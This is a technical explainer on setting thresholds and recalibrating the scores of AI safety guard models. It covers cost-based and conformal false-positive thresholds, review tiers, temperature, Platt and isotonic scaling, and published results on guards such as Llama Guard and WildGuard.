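With $\hat r = 0.85$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval for recall is about 79% to 89%. The interval for the false-positive rate is much narrower, 1.8% to 2.3%, because the set contains 9,800 benign items. A set of 1,000 random items instead of 10,000 would contain only about 20 harmful ones, and if the verifier caught 17 of them, the interval for recall would be 64% to 95%.

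Comparing two thresholds on the same items is easier than measuring either one alone. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 loses the harmful items that score between the two. There are 10 of these among the 200 harmful items, so the interval for the lost recall is about 3 to 9 percentage points. This excludes zero, even though the interval for recall at 0.5, which is 85% to 93%, overlaps with the interval at 0.7.

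### A threshold from costs

Suppose a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$, a miss costs $C_{FN}$ and correct decisions cost nothing. If an item has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the expected cost of flagging it is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and the expected cost of passing it is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no more expensive, when

$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of the threshold formula that also allows for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091, so a 10% chance of harm justifies a flag.

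The formula applies to true probabilities, which the invented verifier's scores are not. Counting a false alarm as one unit and a miss as ten, different thresholds on its raw scores cost:

| Threshold on raw scores | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.091 | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 20 | 800 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 30 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 80 | 850 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |

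Even the lowest band scores above 0.091, so applying the formula to the raw scores flags everything and costs almost five times as much as switching the verifier off. The formula works when applied to the observed frequencies. About 2.4% of items in the 0.6 band and 25% in the 0.8 band are harmful, so 0.091 falls between the two bands. Applying the threshold there flags the same items as a raw threshold of 0.7, for the same cost of 500, so an operator can often move the threshold instead of recalibrating the scores.

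Instead of using the formula, an operator can calculate the total cost of every possible threshold on the labelled set and choose the one with the lowest. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (2006), Sheng and Ling tested this search with decision trees on twelve small datasets, including medical diagnosis and credit. The threshold found by the search had a lower cost than the formula's on nine datasets and tied on one. The trees' probabilities were probably not well calibrated, which would have put the formula at a disadvantage. When two thresholds have the same cost, Sheng and Ling choose the one whose neighbouring thresholds also have low costs, because its cost is less likely to jump on new data.

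Nobody knows exactly how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but a rough estimate is often enough to choose a threshold. For the invented verifier, 0.7 is the best threshold in the table whenever a miss is between 3 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who put the ratio at 5 would choose the same threshold as people who put it at 30.

Rules that don't mention costs still imply a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which trains and tests its own guardrail classifiers, sets one threshold by maximising the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. On the invented verifier, this rule picks 0.5, for a cost of 800 rather than 500. At a base rate of 2%, the rule counts a miss as 49 false alarms, because with 200 harmful items and 9,800 benign ones, one harmful item changes recall 49 times as much as one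 benign item changes the false-positive rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* also uses another threshold, the lowest score of any known harmful item, to avoid all misses on the labelled set. On the invented verifier, this threshold would flag everything. A single mislabelled or unusually well-disguised item can lower the threshold for all traffic.

The damage an error does also varies between items. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the bank gains \$20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses \$20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate transaction and loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a \$100 transaction if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, but a \$1,000 one if it is above 3.8%. By the same reasoning, a verifier that scores categories of harm separately should have a lower threshold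 for help with a bomb than for insults.

Elkan also warns against measuring losses and gains from different baselines. An operator might count a missed attack as a loss of 10 and a blocked attack as a gain of 10. If both figures refer to the same harm, the operator has counted it twice, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.048 instead of 0.091.

### A threshold from a false-positive budget

An operator who can't quantify the harm of a miss may still know how many false alarms users or reviewers will tolerate. The operator can then set a limit on the false-positive rate and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that limit. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification.

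The natural method is to set the threshold so that exactly the permitted share of benign items in the labelled set score above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. A sample is about as likely to understate a threshold's false-positive rate as to overstate it, so when the rate in the sample is right at the limit, the actual rate exceeds the limit about half the time.

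Conformal calibration is a more careful way of counting. It takes four steps:

1. Fix the verifier and score $n$ benign items that it didn't see in training.
2. Score the new item. Call its score $s$.
3. Count the benign items that score at least as high as $s$, add one for the new item itself, and divide by $n+1$. The result is the conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

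4. Flag the item if $p$ is no greater than the chosen limit $\alpha$.

With 2,000 benign items and a limit of 1%, the system flags a new item if no more than 19 of the benign items score as high or higher. The threshold is therefore just above the twentieth-highest benign score.

The method relies on one assumption, exchangeability, meaning that the new benign item and the 2,000 in the set were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new item is then equally likely to have any of the 2,001 ranks, so its chance of being in the top 20 is 20/2,001, just under 1%. Tied scores only make a false alarm less likely. The scores don't have to be calibrated or follow any particular distribution, but exchangeability fails if live traffic changes after the operator collects the benign set.

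A conformal p-value measures how rare a score is among benign items, not how likely an item is to be harmful. An item that scores around 0.8 on the invented verifier has a p-value of about 0.02, because 200 of the 9,800 benign items score as high, but 75% of the items with that score are benign.

The set must also contain only benign items, so unlabelled traffic can't replace it, even when harm is rare. At a base rate of 2%, 2,000 random items would include about 40 harmful ones, and about 24 of those would score around 0.95. They would fill the top 20 places and push the threshold to the top of the scale.

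The conformal limit holds on average over all the benign sets that an operator might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that an operator has only one set, and the false-positive rate for that set may be above the limit. With 2,000 benign items and a limit of 1%, the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% for about 47% of possible sets, although usually not by much.

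Tong and colleagues give a stricter rule. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ benign scores and the system flags anything above it, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

The operator picks the smallest $k$ that keeps this chance below a chosen value, such as 5%. For 2,000 benign items and a 1% limit, the rule leaves 12 benign scores above the threshold instead of 19. Greater certainty requires a higher threshold, which somewhat lowers recall.

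The same formula gives the smallest usable benign set. The most cautious threshold available is the highest benign score, where $k=n$ and the sum reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$. For 95% confidence this must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A limit of 5% requires at least 59 benign items, 1% requires at least 299, and 0.1% requires at least 2,995. Among 299 benign items, one or two would probably fall in the invented verifier's top band, so a threshold at the highest benign score would miss most of the harmful items. With a larger set, the operator can meet the same limit at a lower threshold.

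Setting a threshold from a false-positive budget requires no harmful examples, which is useful when attacks change quickly. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue that detectors trained on known unsafe examples may miss new jailbreaks, and build detectors from safe examples alone. But limiting false alarms doesn't limit misses, so an operator who sets a threshold this way still needs harmful examples to measure how much the verifier catches.

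### ConformalGuard

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on 39,935 emails from public collections. The task was to detect unwanted email rather than harmful prompts, and 71% of the positive examples were spam and 29% were phishing. Three classifiers scored the emails. One was a version of BERT, a small, older language model, fine-tuned for the task. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, neither of them a current model, which were prompted to write down a probability of phishing.

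Bista and colleagues aimed to keep false positives within a 1% limit. They set the ordinary threshold using a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal one using a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. They then measured both on a test set of 7,991.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Ordinary: false-positive rate | Ordinary: recall | Conformal: false-positive rate | Conformal: recall |
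|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold stayed within the limit for all three classifiers, but the loss of recall varied widely. BERT lost almost none, and at a base rate of 2% its false alarms fell from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. GPT-4o lost a third of its detections, and Bista and colleagues would reject it for this use.

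The prompted models did badly because their scores were coarse. GPT-4o used only ten values, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Many emails therefore shared each score, and a threshold had to flag all of them or none. Flagging one more group would have raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.5%, over the limit. Claude gave the same results for any limit from 1% to 5%, but at a limit of 0.1% its recall fell to 4%. The invented verifier behaves similarly if its five bands are its only scores. A 1% limit allows 98 false alarms. A threshold of 0.7 produces 200, so the operator has to use 0.9, which produces 50 but has only 60% recall.

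Bista and colleagues got finer scores by running GPT-4o again with some randomness in its answers and averaging three answers per email. Compared with using one such answer, averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80%, but 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw, which is hard to justify to someone whose message the system has blocked.

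The comparison probably makes ordinary thresholds look worse than they are. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, but the limit allowed only 17. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Perhaps a group of emails had scores tied at the threshold and the system flagged them all, or the validation emails differed from the test emails. If tied scores were the cause, counting the validation emails flagged at the final threshold would have revealed the problem.

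How far the results apply to a safety verifier depends on how it produces its score. A language model that writes its probability as text is likely to output mostly a few round numbers whatever the task, so operators of prompted judges should check how many distinct scores they get. Guard models and probes compute scores from logits or activations, which makes them more like BERT in this respect. BERT's recall is less likely to hold for safety verifiers, because the models may have relied on an email's source as well as its content. A simple text classifier identified which public collection an email came from 97.7% of the time.

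Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples. With 100, BERT's average false-positive rate was the same 0.6%, but it varied so much between samples that some exceeded the 1% limit. They also warn that confirmed-legitimate emails aren't a random sample, because each was labelled for a reason, such as an analyst's review or a customer's confirmation. After any change to the model or the prompt, the operator has to score a new set of legitimate emails and choose the threshold again.

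### Separate thresholds for alerts and blocking

Blocking a benign request does more damage than sending it to a reviewer, so the two actions need different thresholds. Suppose that a miss has a loss of 10 and a wrongful block a loss of 1, as before, and that each review has a loss of 0.3. Assume also that the item is held until it is reviewed and that reviewers are always right. For an item with probability $p$ of being harmful, the expected loss is $10p$ for passing, $1-p$ for blocking and 0.3 for review. Passing has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below 0.03, blocking when $p$ is above 0.7, and review in between.

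Given the observed frequencies in the invented verifier's bands, this scheme passes the bottom three bands, sends the 200 items that score around 0.8 to reviewers, and blocks the top band. On the raw scores, the thresholds are 0.7 for an alert and 0.9 for a block. The 30 misses cost 300, the reviews cost 60 and the 50 wrongful blocks cost 50, for a total of 410, compared with 500 for the best single threshold. If each review cost 0.6 instead, the total would be 470. If each cost more than about 0.9, no item would be worth reviewing, because blocking would start to beat review at a lower chance of harm than review would need to beat passing.

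A false-positive budget can have tiers as well. ConformalGuard clears emails with a p-value above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest, though staff can reverse a block. If exchangeability holds, then on average at most 10% of legitimate emails are reviewed or blocked, at most 1% reach a specialist or are blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked.

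Based on its results, Claude Sonnet 4 would block 72.9% of unwanted emails, send 14.6% to specialists and 9.5% to analysts, and let 3% through. If 2% of 10,000 emails were unwanted, analysts would read about 510 legitimate emails to find 19 unwanted ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss an unwanted email, which the budget alone doesn't take into account.

An operator might also want to limit misses among the items the system passes or blocks without review. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) develops a method that controls both kinds of error in this way and leaves uncertain items undecided. The minimum sample size applies to each class separately, so limits of 1% on both kinds of error, each at 95% confidence, require at least 299 benign items and 299 harmful ones. If 2% of items are harmful, an operator would need to label a random sample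 of about 15,000 to find 299 harmful ones.

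## Recalibrating the scores, and when it has no effect

Resetting a threshold is enough for an operator who only has to decide which items to flag, but it doesn't change the scores. Some uses, such as the cost formula or a rule that sends an item to a reviewer when the chance of harm is between 3% and 70%, need scores that work as probabilities. For these uses, the operator can fit a map from the old scores to the observed frequencies without changing the model.

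The most common maps work on the logit of the score, which is the logarithm of the odds of harm:

$$\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For a guard model that chooses between two labels, the logit of the score is the difference $z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$. It is zero at a score of 0.5, positive above that and negative below.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the method Hu used in *Safety-Flag*, divides the logit by a fitted temperature $T$:

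$$s' = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The operator usually chooses the $T$ that minimises the log loss on a labelled set. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct label. Because $T$ is the only number to fit, a small set can be enough.

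The limitation follows from the formula. Dividing a number by a positive $T$ never changes its sign, so

$$s > 0.5 \iff \text{logit}(s) > 0 \iff \frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T} > 0 \iff s' > 0.5$$

A verifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags exactly the same items before and after, as Hu's models did.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, derives a lower bound on calibration error from this. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 but fewer than half of its answers are correct, ECE stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy, whatever the temperature. Shen tested eleven small language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was the highest one allowed, 100, and ECE ended within about three percentage points of the bound. For instance, the smallest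 Qwen2.5 model answered 22.4% of one set correctly, so its bound was 27.6%, and temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 28.3%.

These were general-knowledge questions, but the same arithmetic applies to the items that a safety verifier flags. At a threshold of 0.5, every flagged item scores at least 0.5, so if fewer than half of them are harmful, no temperature can bring their average score down to the share that are harmful. The invented verifier has a precision of 23.1% at that threshold, so its flagged items will score at least 26.9 percentage points too high on average. Other verifiers are likely to have this problem when harm is rare, because low precision is common then.

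The temperature that minimizes log loss can even make the important scores worse. For the invented verifier, that temperature is about 0.56, because the 8,610 items in the bottom band have scores that are too high and outnumber everything else. It lowers their score from 0.1 to 0.02 but raises the middle band's score from 0.6 to 0.67. Only 2.4% of the items in the middle band are harmful, so their score was already too high. ECE falls from 14.1% to 7.1%, but the verifier still flags the same 780 items.

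### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$s' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\bigr)$$

The slope rescales the logits, as the temperature does. The shift $b$ adds the same amount to every logit, so a negative $b$ lowers every score and can move some below 0.5. For the invented verifier, the fitted slope is about 1.49 and the fitted shift is about −3.45. The table compares the result with temperature scaling and isotonic regression, the next method.

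| Raw score | Observed share harmful | After temperature | After Platt | After isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.18 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 0.6 | 2.4% | 0.67 | 0.055 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 | 25.0% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 70.6% | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ECE on these items | | 7.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Items flagged at 0.5 | | 780 | 170 | 170 |

With the threshold still at 0.5, the verifier now flags only the top band, as it would with a threshold of 0.91 on the raw scores. Recalibration has not improved the ranking.

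Recalibration gives the operator scores that work in the cost formula. When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the formula sets the threshold at 0.091, which now falls between the recalibrated scores of 0.055 and 0.20. That threshold therefore flags the same 370 items as the best raw threshold for that ratio, 0.7, instead of flagging everything.

In Shen's results, the smallest Gemma 3 model had an ECE of 68.7% on a set of science questions. Temperature scaling reduced it to 26.2%, and Platt scaling reduced it to 3.0%. But the model's confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.516, and Platt scaling didn't change that. The ECE fell mostly because the model now gives its answers a confidence of about 25%, and about 25% of them are right.

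Platt scaling gives inaccurate probabilities when its two parameters can't fit the shape of the calibration curve. In the example, it gives 5.5% to a band where 2.4% of items are harmful and 20% to one where 25% are. If a verifier ranked items worse than chance on the labelled set, the fitted slope could also be negative, which would reverse their order. All 22 of Shen's fitted slopes were positive.

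### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of harmful items doesn't fall as the score rises. Among all non-decreasing functions, it finds the one that fits the labels best:

$$\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_i \bigl(g(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

The fitted map is a step function with one value per step, and the number of steps depends on the data. Wherever the observed share of harmful items falls from one score to the next, the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined share. In the invented example, the observed shares already rise from band to band, so the map copies them. This makes the ECE zero on the items used for fitting, which is not evidence of good calibration on new ones.

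When samples are small, isotonic regression can create ties by merging bands whose observed shares are out of order. The bands at 0.3 and 0.6 each contain only ten harmful items, and another sample of traffic might contain 14 in the lower band and 8 in the upper one. The observed shares would then be 2.3% and 2.0%, and isotonic regression would give both bands a score of 0.022. A threshold could no longer separate the two bands, as it could with the raw scores.

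Shen fitted isotonic regression to 200 questions at a time, which merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into one. The resulting ECE was close to that of Platt scaling and sometimes lower, but Shen used Platt scaling to decide which answers to send to a person because Platt scaling kept every level. Merging is less of a risk for an operator with thousands of labels and finely spaced scores.

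### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space or "N/A", and records its unsafe score $s_0$. The method treats any departure from 0.5 on this input as bias and divides each label's probability by its value there. After rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to 1, this amounts to

$$\text{logit}(s') = \text{logit}(s) - \text{logit}(s_0)$$

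Contextual calibration is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a shift taken from a single input. It can therefore move scores across 0.5, but not necessarily in the right direction. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard gave an input of a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. Correcting for that multiplies the odds of harm by 199, which raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. Five of the six guards they tested on prompts rated the space as more likely safe than unsafe, so contextual calibration would make all five flag more prompts. This would usually make things worse for an operator whose verifier already blocks too much.

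A variant called batch calibration replaces $s_0$ with the average score over a batch of unlabelled traffic. It works best if about half of the batch is harmful, which is rarely true of live traffic. The invented verifier has an average score of 0.16, so batch calibration would move the items at 0.3 up to 0.69 and flag 610 more items, of which ten are harmful. In Liu and colleagues' tests, batch calibration increased the average ECE on prompts for all six guards.

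### Tests on guard models

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and contextual calibration on their nine guard models, using twelve datasets. They fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. The table gives average ECE on seven sets of prompts and four sets of responses. Three of the guards don't accept a prompt by itself.

| Guard model | Prompts: raw | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: raw | Temperature | Contextual |
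|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
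| HarmBench-Llama | | | | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | | | | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | | | | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On single sets of prompts, ECE ranged from 4.4% to 68.1%.

Temperature scaling hardly changed the results on prompts, partly because the temperature was fitted on a different dataset, XSTest. When Liu and colleagues fitted it on 100 examples from the same collection as the test prompts, Llama Guard's ECE on those prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature. Much of the remaining error comes from harmful prompts scored on the wrong side of 0.5, and temperature scaling cannot move a score across that threshold. On the same prompts, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful items while flagging only 2.4% of benign ones.

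Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it lowered average ECE for every guard except WildGuard. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and any shift towards "unsafe" improves the results there. Without those two sets, contextual calibration would have raised the average ECE of Llama Guard 2 from 20.7% to 22.0% and that of Llama Guard 3 from 19.2% to 19.9%. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two harmful sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, about two-thirds of which is benign.

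WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on jailbreak prompts, and temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 34.3%. An F1 of 92.8% requires at least 86.6% of the verdicts to be correct, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points. If both figures come from the same verdicts, most of the error must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. Contextual calibration, which raises WildGuard's unsafe scores, lowered its ECE to 26.2%.

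Some errors depend on the input in a way that no map of the score can correct. Liu and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify a blank response, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Its average probability for "safe" was 63% after harmless prompts but only 16% after harmful ones. The score depended partly on the prompt, and a map that receives only the final score can't separate the prompt's effect from the response's.

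These findings are about models from 2023 and 2024, but newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the largest Qwen3Guard had a higher ECE than the older Llama Guard 3. The paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe", had the lowest average ECE, at 8.8%.

A larger comparison in 2026 found that recalibration can work much better than it did for Liu and colleagues. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* covers 18 guard models from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner families on ten benchmarks. Their ECE ranged from 6% to 28% at first, and fell below 2.5% in most cases after recalibration with isotonic regression, Platt scaling or temperature scaling. The first two methods may explain part of the difference, since both can correct errors that a temperature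 can't. Fitting on examples closer to the test data would also help.

The same study uses the recalibrated scores to decide which items a cascade passes from a 2-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one. The cascade cost 55% less to run than the larger model, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of that model's. How much recalibration contributes to such a saving depends on the method. Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order of confidence, so an operator could get the same cascade from raw scores by choosing a different cut-off. Platt scaling also shifts the scores, which changes which items are closest to 0.5 and therefore go to the larger model.

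### Saturated scores

A recalibration map uses only the score, so it can't separate items with the same score, and an increasing map can't move a harmful item above a benign one that scores higher. Both limits matter most when a verifier's scores are saturated, meaning nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a verifier gives a score of exactly 1, the maximum, to 150 of 200 harmful items and to 294 of 9,800 benign ones. Any threshold flags either all of these items or nothing. The false-positive rate is therefore either zero or at least 3%, so a limit of 1% means a recall of zero. Flagging a random third of the group would meet the limit, but recall would be only 25%.

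Saturation is a particular problem for guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe prompts and responses, and tested it on nine labelled sets with and without reasoning. In both cases they took the score from the probabilities of the label tokens. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, the guard had an average recall of 76.9% and a false-positive rate of 15.3%. Raising the threshold to keep the false-positive rate within 5% reduced recall to 46.0%, and a limit of 1% reduced it to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the same model had a recall of 40.0% at the 1% limit.

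The scores were somewhat informative. If all the flagged items had shared one score, picking among them at random until false positives reached 1% would have given a recall of about 5%. The observed recall was 13.8%, which is still far too low for most uses.

Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to the reasoning by cutting it off after each token and reading the score. In one example, the model's estimate of the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. The average score of falsely flagged items rose similarly on the safety sets and on hallucination tests, where the model checked answers against supplied documents. By the end, the model was nearly as certain of its false alarms as of its correct detections, so few thresholds could separate them.

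The 1% figures for single datasets are fragile. With reasoning, recall on XSTest's responses fell from 97.4% at the default threshold to zero at the 1% limit. Some sets contain only a few hundred benign items. The HarmBench responses that Liu and colleagues used include 326 benign ones, so a 1% limit allows three false alarms, and four mislabelled items with top scores would ruin the result. The comparison between reasoning and no reasoning is more reliable, because both used the same items and labels.

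*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examines a more extreme case, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard for text and images. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. This was a single guard, so the degree of saturation may not be typical.

Before giving up on saturated scores, an operator should check whether rounding caused the ties. Scores of 0.9999 and 0.99999 both become 1.000 when software rounds them to three decimals, but their logits differ by 2.3. Saving the gap between the label logits instead of the rounded probability preserves that difference. Saving the gap won't help if the benign items have the higher logits.

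### Separating tied scores

Separating tied items requires a second source of information. The simplest option is to skip the reasoning and read the score from the label probabilities. Chegini and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, on the same safety sets as the fine-tuned guard. At the 1% limit, its recall was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 was worse, with a recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, probably because the stated numbers were as coarse as those from the prompted email classifiers in ConformalGuard.

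Na built a label-only guard, ResponseGuard, which computes a score in a single pass. Its ECE was 4.3%, and fitting one temperature lowered that to 1.5%. On harmful responses, its average F1 was 77.3%, slightly above the reasoning guard's 76.6%, and it took 68 milliseconds per verdict instead of ten seconds. On harmful prompts, the reasoning guard did better, 78.7% against 75.9%, mostly because of the image sets. The two guards were trained on the same collection of examples but started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

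*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), also by Na, comes closer by training guards with and without reasoning on the same base model. Reasoning didn't measurably improve accuracy, and it changed the guard's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs. A label-only guard with 395 million parameters was as accurate as a reasoning guard three times its size and had much higher recall at a strict false-positive limit. But Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning usually raised accuracy, by as much as 11.1% for fine-tuned models. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of 10% might therefore prefer a guard that reasons, but one with a limit of 1% probably shouldn't rely on the reasoning guard's score alone.

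Label-only scoring doesn't guarantee well-spread scores either. Liu and colleagues tested guards that don't reason, and several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. *Safety Reconstructed* showed guards each prompt a few words at a time and found that scores often jumped from low to nearly certain at a single phrase, such as "credit card details". Before choosing a guard for a strict limit, an operator should check how its scores for benign items are distributed near the top of the scale.

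The other option is to average several scores for each item. Chegini and colleagues averaged two scores from QwQ-32B, one with reasoning and one without. If two items both score 1 with reasoning but 0.9 and 0.4 without it, their averages are 0.95 and 0.7, and a threshold can separate them. On one set of medical questions, recall at the 1% limit was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. Averaging matched or beat the better of the two modes across the hallucination sets, but they didn't report results for averaging on safety detection.

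Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% limit on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The instruction changes the model's input, so it can change the ranking, which remapping the finished score can't do. Reasoning still did worse overall than label-only scoring at that limit.

Averaging repeated runs of the same reasoning guard looks less promising, although it gave GPT-4o finer scores in the ConformalGuard tests. Na ran the guard five times on each text and found that two runs disagreed on only 2.5% of texts on average. Five runs make ten pairs, and a split verdict makes at least four of them disagree, so at most about 6% of texts can have had split verdicts. For nearly all the others, the average would be close to 0 or 1. Averaging could still help if the false alarms were concentrated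 among the texts with split verdicts, but Na didn't test this.

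## Measuring the error that recalibration leaves

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 10, moving the hypothetical verifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts its total loss from 800 to 500. No other threshold does better, and no increasing map of the scores can reduce the loss further. A better model might, but an operator would want to know by how much before paying for one.

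In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to use labelled examples to estimate how much a classifier's decisions could improve. They split the avoidable loss from those decisions into two parts. Recalibration removes the part caused by miscalibration but leaves the part caused by grouping loss, which is the spread of true probabilities among items with the same score.

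### Splitting the avoidable cost

For an item whose true probability of being harmful is $q$, the expected cost of passing it minus the expected cost of flagging it is

$$q\,C_{FN} - (1-q)\,C_{FP} = C\,(q - t^*), \qquad C = C_{FP}+C_{FN}$$

where $t^*$ is the threshold from the cost formula, here 1/11 or 0.0909. The wrong decision about this item therefore costs $C\,|q-t^*|$ more than the right one. Decision theorists call this extra cost regret. It is small for an item whose probability is close to $t^*$, because flagging and passing then cost nearly the same.

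For a rule that uses only the score, the relevant probability is the calibration curve, $c(s)$. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the best such rule flags an item when $c(s) \ge t^*$. In other words, recalibrating the scores and then applying the cost formula is at least as good as any other way of using the score. A system with any other rule has a calibration regret at each score of

$$R_{\text{cal}}(s) = \begin{cases} C\,|c(s)-t^*| & \text{if its decision differs from the recalibrated one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

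The grouping regret is the further reduction in loss from knowing each item's true probability instead of the average true probability of items with the same score. The two regrets add up to the total avoidable loss.

At a threshold of 0.5, the invented verifier's decisions differ from the recalibrated ones only in the band at 0.6. The system flags those 410 items, but only 2.44% of them are harmful, so passing them would be cheaper. The calibration regret is

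$$11 \times |0.0244 - 0.0909| \times 410 \approx 300$$

which is exactly the saving from moving the threshold to 0.7. Flagging the band costs 400 units in false alarms, and passing it costs 100 units in misses.

At a threshold of 0.7, the calibration regret is zero although the ECE is still 14.1%, because calibration regret includes only the errors that lead to a wrong decision, while ECE includes all of them. Temperature scaling halved the verifier's ECE but changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so it would not have reduced the regret there.

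Applying the cost formula to the raw scores flags everything and has a calibration regret of 9,300 units. Calibration regret also depends on the ratio of costs, so a miscalibrated verifier may have none at one ratio and a great deal at another. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that applying the formula directly to the scores gives zero calibration regret at every ratio only if the verifier is calibrated.

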